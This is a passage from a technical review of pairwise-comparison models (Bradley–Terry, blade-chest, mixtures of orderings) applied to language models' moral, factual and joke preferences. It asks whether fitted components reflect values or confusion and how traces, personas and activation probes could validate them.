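In the moral dilemmas, z could be how much weight an answer gives to protecting the young. As z changes, the ordering shifts gradually, whereas a two-component model jumps between two orderings. The two models can give similar choice probabilities, a problem Chawla and colleagues acknowledge. But normal noise cannot produce a majority cycle, even if it is unequal, correlated or both, so enough clear majority cycles would rule out the normal-noise model.

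Noise with other shapes can produce majority cycles even when it is independent. Makhijani and Ugander give an example with three dice:

- A has the faces 2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9
- B has the faces 1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8
- C has the faces 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7

If each item's score varies independently, A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A, each with probability 5/9. Independent scores can make all three probabilities as high as 0.62, while a mix of orderings can make them as high as 0.67. A majority cycle with probabilities below 0.62 could therefore come from independent scores, even if none of the orderings they produce reflects a coherent set of values.

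### Models that allow true cycles

The remaining rivals do not require any answer to come from an ordering. One of them gives each item a position in two dimensions instead of a score. As Makhijani and Ugander describe it, this extension of Bradley–Terry makes preferences stronger the further apart two items are:

p(i,j) = logistic( ± distance between i and j ).

The sign is positive if i won most of its comparisons with j in the data, and negative otherwise. An unseen pair has no comparisons in the data, so the model cannot predict which item wins without an additional rule.

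The blade-chest model gives each item two vectors, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence. The log odds that A beats B are

|blade(B) − chest(A)|² − |blade(A) − chest(B)|²,

so A has an advantage if its blade is close to B's chest and B's blade is far from A's chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) shows how two dimensions can represent rock-paper-scissors: each item's blade goes exactly where the chest of the item it beats is. A second version, which *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) sets out alongside the first, uses products instead of distances:

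blade(A) · chest(B) − blade(B) · chest(A).

The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* has the same form as this second version. With two coordinates x and y for each item, the log odds that i beats j are

x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j).

If y is 1 for every item, this is x(i) − x(j), which is the Bradley–Terry model. If instead A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle with a squared radius of 3, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.93. This cycle is stronger than any mix of orderings can produce.

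| Model | Free parameters for 50 items | Majority cycles | Cycles with every choice at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with coin flips | 50 | no | no |
| Thurstone with unequal normal noise | 98 | no | no |
| General preference model, two coordinates | 97 | yes | yes |
| Blade-chest, two dimensions | 196 | yes | yes |
| Five components with coin flips | 254 | yes | no |

The general preference model with two coordinates can represent stronger cycles than five components can, with less than half as many parameters, so it would be a strong baseline on the same folds. Another option is the general framework in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025), which assumes that the table of choice probabilities is approximately low-rank, meaning that a few numbers per item nearly determine it. That assumption makes it possible to fill in missing pairs.

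### Head-to-head results so far

There seems to be no published test of a multi-ordering model against these competing models on repeated choices from a single language model. The closest results come from other kinds of data.

*EigenBench* (2025) fits comparisons in which language models judge other language models. It gives each judged model several coordinates and each judge its own weighting of them, which amounts to one ordering per judge. The largest possible number of coordinates often predicted held-out comparisons best, but two coordinates did almost as well. This suggests that a few coordinates can capture most of the disagreement between judges. The result does not show whether a single judge has more than one ordering.

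*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* compares trained reward models, which predict preferences from the text of the responses. On RewardBench, a standard reward-model test, the general preference model scored 82.3 per cent and Bradley–Terry 74.9 per cent when both used a small base model. With a larger base model the scores were 91.9 and 90.6 per cent, and Bradley–Terry was ahead in two of the four categories, safety and reasoning. These figures use whichever number of coordinates scored best on the benchmark, which favours the general preference model. On the four datasets with built-in cycles, the general preference model predicted every choice correctly, while Bradley–Terry got between 50 and 63 per cent right. No single ordering can get more than two of the three choices in a cycle right, so the results on these datasets mainly confirm that the general preference model can learn cycles.

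Makhijani and Ugander's comparison shows why the model that predicts best may not describe how the choices were made. They fitted three models that allow cycles, each with about three parameters per item, to seven elections, a set of joke ratings and results from a fighting game. The models predicted the elections about equally well. On the jokes, a model that takes a vote among three scores before each choice had an error of 0.021, compared with 0.031 for both blade-chest and a three-dimensional version of Bradley–Terry.

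But Makhijani and Ugander had made the joke comparisons from people's rankings. Each choice came from one person's ordering, so the true process was a mix of orderings, with no vote among scores. The voting model won because it approximated this process best of the three models tested, none of which was a mixture. It also had few cycles to fit, since only 90 of the 161,700 triples of jokes were cyclic. Their random split may have put answers about the same pair in both the training and the test data, which would make their test easier than Chawla and colleagues' test.

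Nobody seems to have published a reply to Chawla and colleagues' paper so far. *Do large language models rank moral values?* conflicts with their conclusion, finding "little evidence" that language models' moral choices come from several transitive rankings. It tests whether such rankings could reproduce the choice probabilities exactly, which is much stricter than testing whether they predict unseen pairs better than Bradley–Terry does. A multi-ordering model could fail to reproduce the probabilities exactly and still predict unseen pairs better than Bradley–Terry on the same choices, if it usefully approximates a process that does not draw orderings at all.

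## Interpreting the recovered orderings

A component that improves predictions could be a set of values that a language model applies, or a mistake that it makes, in some of its answers. It could also be a meaningless artifact of the fit, which adds orderings to reproduce choice probabilities that arose in another way. In a footnote, Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings. Elsewhere they go further by naming some of the moral components after ethical outlooks.

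### Who the moral components protect

In the moral dilemmas, each item combines a kind of pedestrian, such as an executive or a pregnant woman, with a crossing signal that may show whether that person is crossing legally. The chooser picks which of two people the car should sacrifice, and Chawla and colleagues record that person as the winner. A high score therefore means the chooser tends to sacrifice that person, and a low score means the chooser tends to spare them.

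They fitted the same model to human answers from the Moral Machine experiment, an online study with millions of participants, and found three components.

| Human component | Share of comparisons | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability-protective | 59% | Children and pregnant women, over executives and criminals |
| Status-protective | 26% | Doctors, executives and people who obey the law, over children and pregnant women |
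| Remainder | 15% | No pattern reported |

These percentages are shares of comparisons, not of people. The fit does not account for who gave each answer, so the 26 per cent could come from a minority who always protect high-status people or from many people who sometimes do.

Gemma 4 31B has a single component, and its Spearman correlation (the correlation between items' places in two rankings) with the largest human component is 0.68. Two rankings with that correlation typically agree on about three quarters of pairs, so the resemblance is clear but far from complete. Gemma 3 12B has two main components, neither of which matches either of the named human components. One of Gemma 3 12B's components favors saving pregnant women but sacrificing children in strollers. The overall rankings of the two Gemma models are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

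Chawla and colleagues conclude that the newer Gemma "succeeds at alignment" where the older one did not. That description is generous, because the newer model resembles the largest human component but has nothing corresponding to the second.

A component that reverses another needs particular care in this task, because a language model might sometimes name the person to save instead of the person to sacrifice. Suppose it does so in 20 per cent of answers and otherwise follows one ordering. If d is the gap between two scores, the choice probability is

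0.8σ(d) + 0.2(1 − σ(d)) = 0.2 + 0.6σ(d).

If a fifth of answers follow the exact opposite of the values behind the rest, the choice probabilities are the same as for one ordering with coin flips in 40 per cent of answers. The fit therefore cannot distinguish between opposite values, random picking and misreading. The data can support a separate status-protective component only if its order, or the gaps between its items, differ from a mirror image of the first component.

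### What the factual components imply

Factual questions have right answers, so mistakes are easier to recognise. Denver, for example, is the 19th-largest US city, but two DeepSeek-R1 14B components rank it third and the dominant one ranks it 41st. Qwen 2.5 14B's components differ in a similar way on Louisville, the 24th-largest.

The factual components are not plausibly rival values, but the moral components come from the same fit and are only slightly more numerous. Chawla and colleagues attribute the moral ones to "value pluralism" and the factual ones to "structured confusion". They base this distinction on the type of task, not on a difference they found between the components. A language model's answers to a moral dilemma can also reflect confusion, for example if it overlooks the crossing signal.

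A researcher can look for values by checking whether the scores of related items shift together from one component to another. If two components differ in how much they favour the young, children's scores should shift relative to adults', regardless of the crossing signal. The researcher could try to predict the difference between two components' scores from the pedestrians' age, status, sex and legality. If these attributes explain little, and a few unrelated items account for most of the difference, the components look more like the confusion about Denver. The Gemma 3 12B component that separates pregnant women from children in strollers would probably do badly on this test.

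A component could pass the test without being a value system, because mistakes can also share a theme. For example, a model that wrongly believed heavier isotopes always decay faster would misplace many isotopes in a regular way. A single component is also not a sign of conviction. Gemma 4 31B has a single component on city populations, where its scores closely follow the true figures, but a single component on half-lives may only reflect a lack of knowledge.

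The joke components are harder to interpret, because Chawla and colleagues do not describe what the jokes favoured by each component have in common. They reject one simple explanation, that training a model to match human preferences makes its taste more uniform. Gemma 4 31B has one ordering for the moral dilemmas but an effective number of 3.12 orderings for jokes, the second highest of the seven models.

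Some of the joke orderings may come from the instructions. If the comedian role in half of the wordings changes a model's ranking, the pooled answers contain two equally weighted orderings, and the effective number of orderings is 2. GPT-OSS 20B has an effective number of 2.00 on jokes and 1.99 on half-lives, where half of the wordings also include role-play. The match may be a coincidence. Role-play also cannot be the whole explanation, because the model's choices break strong transitivity even within a single wording. Fitting the answers with and without role-play separately would show how much role-play contributes.

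### Components that correspond to nothing

The fit may also add components only because its noise model is wrong, the problem Cai and colleagues raised. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) describes such errors as "frequent, perhaps even invariable" in practice.

Sometimes there is independent reason to think the components are real. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* gives the example of electrical recordings from several neurons, where there is a true number of sources even if the shape of each signal is uncertain. The human moral data are somewhat similar because they come from separate people. A researcher with records of who gave each answer could check whether a component corresponds to a group of those people.

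When a language model answers directly, its probabilities are the same every time it gets the same prompt, so nothing inside the model differs between an answer the fit assigns to the first component and one it assigns to the second. A component of the fit can then at most be one of several influences on a single probability. But the computation changes when the researcher changes the wording or the order of the options, and in a reasoning model it also changes with each sampled chain of reasoning. In those cases, different answers could come from different orderings.

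### Agreement between models

If the components are real, comparing models by their overall rankings can mislead in both directions. Two invented pairs of models show how.

| | Model X | Model Y | Overall rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ordering in common | ABC in every answer | BAC in half, ACB in half | Both ABC |
| Both orderings in common | ABC in 60%, CBA in 40% | ABC in 40%, CBA in 60% | Exact opposites |

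In the first pair, Y's average win rates are 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. Its overall ranking is therefore ABC, although it never uses that ordering.

Chawla and colleagues report that, on the moral dilemmas, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B have similar overall rankings, but some of their components disagree. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B also have similar overall rankings, but their components have little in common. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B have dissimilar overall rankings but some components that agree. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B agree in both their overall rankings and their components, while OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B disagree in both.

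Several of these examples are weak. Qwen 2.5 14B's fit on the moral dilemmas failed the convergence checks, which undermines two of the five examples. DeepSeek-R1 14B's effective number is almost at the cap, so its components may be artefacts. Comparing up to five components with up to five others also gives as many as 25 correlations, and the highest of 25 would average about 0.28 even if the rankings were all unrelated. The comparison between Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B avoids the first two problems and is the best example of two models with similar overall rankings but different components.

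### For and against averaging

Developers face the same problem when they train a reward model on comparisons from people who disagree, or from a language model that judges in their place. A single Bradley–Terry fit treats all the comparisons as if one person had made them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) calls this person a "mythical user", whose preferences best explain the data but need not match any real user's.

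According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the fit combines different annotators' preferences by a particular voting rule, the Borda score, which is an option's average share of wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Across all pairs, red wins seven times, blue six and green two, so red comes first even though three of the five people prefer blue to both other colours. If a judge used the first ordering for 40 per cent of its verdicts and the second for 60 per cent, the fit would also rank red first, even though the judge would choose blue over red 60 per cent of the time.

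Whether this is a failure depends on what the orderings represent. If they are the preferences of five people, red is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank blue last. If the orderings are mistaken, averaging them can bring the result closer to the truth. In the simplified Denver example, the city's average number of wins puts it at about 26th, which is closer to its true place, around 19th, than either ordering puts it. Averaging works here because the two orderings err in opposite directions, and it would not correct a mistake that every ordering shared.

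The case against averaging is stronger when the components are values and each user sees only one answer. Suppose a language model had the same three components as the human data. A ranking of its average choices would mostly reflect the largest component, at 59 per cent, and people relying on the ranking would not learn that about a quarter of answers follow an ordering that protects executives over children. Publishing the choice probabilities with the ranking would show how often the model departs from it, even without a fitted mixture. Fitting a mixture adds a claim about which departures belong together, so its value depends on whether the components are real.

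A reasoning model might also combine several views before it answers. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, on 8,262 problems. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the same training in reasoning. Shifts of perspective were 21 percentage points more common in R1's traces, and attempts to reconcile conflicting views were 19 points more common. They link these behaviours to higher accuracy, which supports combining views when a question has a right answer. But reconciling views within one answer is closer to taking a vote than to drawing one ordering, so the result does not support the model that Chawla and colleagues fitted. The study did not test preferences for cycles.

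### Checking components against reasoning traces

Besides the problem of correlated noise, Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the components "lack independent validation". They suggest looking for the components in reasoning traces or in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. No published study appears to have done either, but related work shows what such tests would involve.

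A method already exists for classifying the traces from the moral dilemmas. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave language models 640 trolley problems and had another model label the reasons in their answers. The 16 labels include "Save the Vulnerable" and "Max Future Contribution", which are close to the two named human components. The labelling agreed fairly well with human annotation (F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect).

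Reasons that models gave before deciding predicted their choices better than reasons they gave afterwards. But this result is a correlation across models, between how often a model cites a given reason and how often it saves the larger group. It does not show that a single model chooses differently when it gives different reasons.

To test whether the components are real, a researcher has to compare answers within one model, for example by sorting them by the main reason in each trace and calculating each group's choice probabilities. If the components are real, each group should fit one of the orderings, and its share of the answers should be close to that component's weight. However, the label must not already reveal the choice. If the model writes in a trace that the child should live, we can predict that the adult dies, whether or not the model has a general ordering. The test should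 therefore estimate each group's ordering from some pairs and use it to predict choices between other pairs.

A trace may also mention several reasons. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) handles this by recording whether a reason is omitted from the trace, mentioned but not acted on, or mentioned and acted on. Even a reason in the last category may not have produced the choice.

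The method suits models that already reason before answering, because asking other models to reason would change the choices under study. In Samway and colleagues' experiments, a measure of how often models saved the larger group was 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first.

### Checking components against personas

A single model's preferences can change greatly when the prompt gives it a persona. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon et al., 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 10,000 dilemmas under each of 14 personas. GPT-4o tended to protect people of higher status when told that it was conservative and people of lower status when told that it was progressive. Human preferences differed much less between the corresponding groups, such as older or religious people, and no group's average preference reversed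 on any of the nine dimensions studied. If the status-protective component describes a group of people, they are probably a minority in all of these groups.

The results for GPT-4o resemble the split between the two named components, but they show only that an instruction can produce such orderings. The multi-ordering explanation requires the model to use them without being told to. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that default answers are a mix of personas. GPT-4o's average moral score was higher without a persona than under any of the personas tested. An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers it combines, so the default answers were not a mix of GPT-4o's answers under those personas alone, though they could be a mix that includes others.

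Sensitivity to personas is also distinct from variation under a fixed instruction. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) measured both in 15 models with a moral questionnaire. The most persona-sensitive model was only 1.6 times as sensitive as the least, whereas consistency within a persona varied more than tenfold between models. Several orderings under one instruction would affect consistency within a persona, so a model's ability to adopt many personas is weak evidence about whether it has several orderings under one instruction.

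Personas could still provide a good test of the components. A researcher would fit the components to answers given without a persona, then keep their scores fixed and adjust only the weights to fit answers given under a persona, such as a conservative one. With five components, only four weights would be free to vary in predicting 1,225 choice probabilities. If the reweighted components predicted those probabilities well, the persona would be changing the mix of orderings that were already present, whereas a need to change the scores would mean that the persona had introduced a new ordering.

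### Checking components against activations

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences inside the model. They asked Gemma 3 27B to choose between tasks under six personas and without one, and estimated a score for each task in each condition. The scores without a persona correlated at −0.15 with those of an "evil" persona, and no two sets of scores correlated above 0.51.

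They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict the scores from the condition without a persona. When they applied the probe to activations under the evil persona, its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with that persona's own scores. This correlation is weak but positive, whereas a negative one would be expected if the probe had only predicted the default preferences.

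Gilg and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Averaged over the six personas, this moved the probability of choosing a given task from about 0.05 to 0.95. The method had no comparable effect on Qwen 3.5 122B. The researchers do not claim that the direction they found is the only one.

Their results suggest that different personas partly share the same internal machinery for preferences. They do not show that the model has several orderings when the prompt stays the same, because the method estimates only one set of scores for each persona. A linear probe also cannot discover a cycle. If w is the probe's set of weights and x and y are the activations for two options considered separately, then

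w·(x − y) = w·x − w·y.

The prediction is always a difference between two scores, whatever process produced the choices. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) likewise concludes that linear probes cannot determine whether a preference belongs to each option or exists only in the comparison.

To validate the components, a researcher would need to find a separate direction for each one and intervene on it. When the first component's direction is suppressed, the model's choices should follow the second component, including on pairs not used to find the directions. Gemma 3 12B would be a good model to start with, because it has two main components on the moral dilemmas and is in the same family as the model on which the steering worked.
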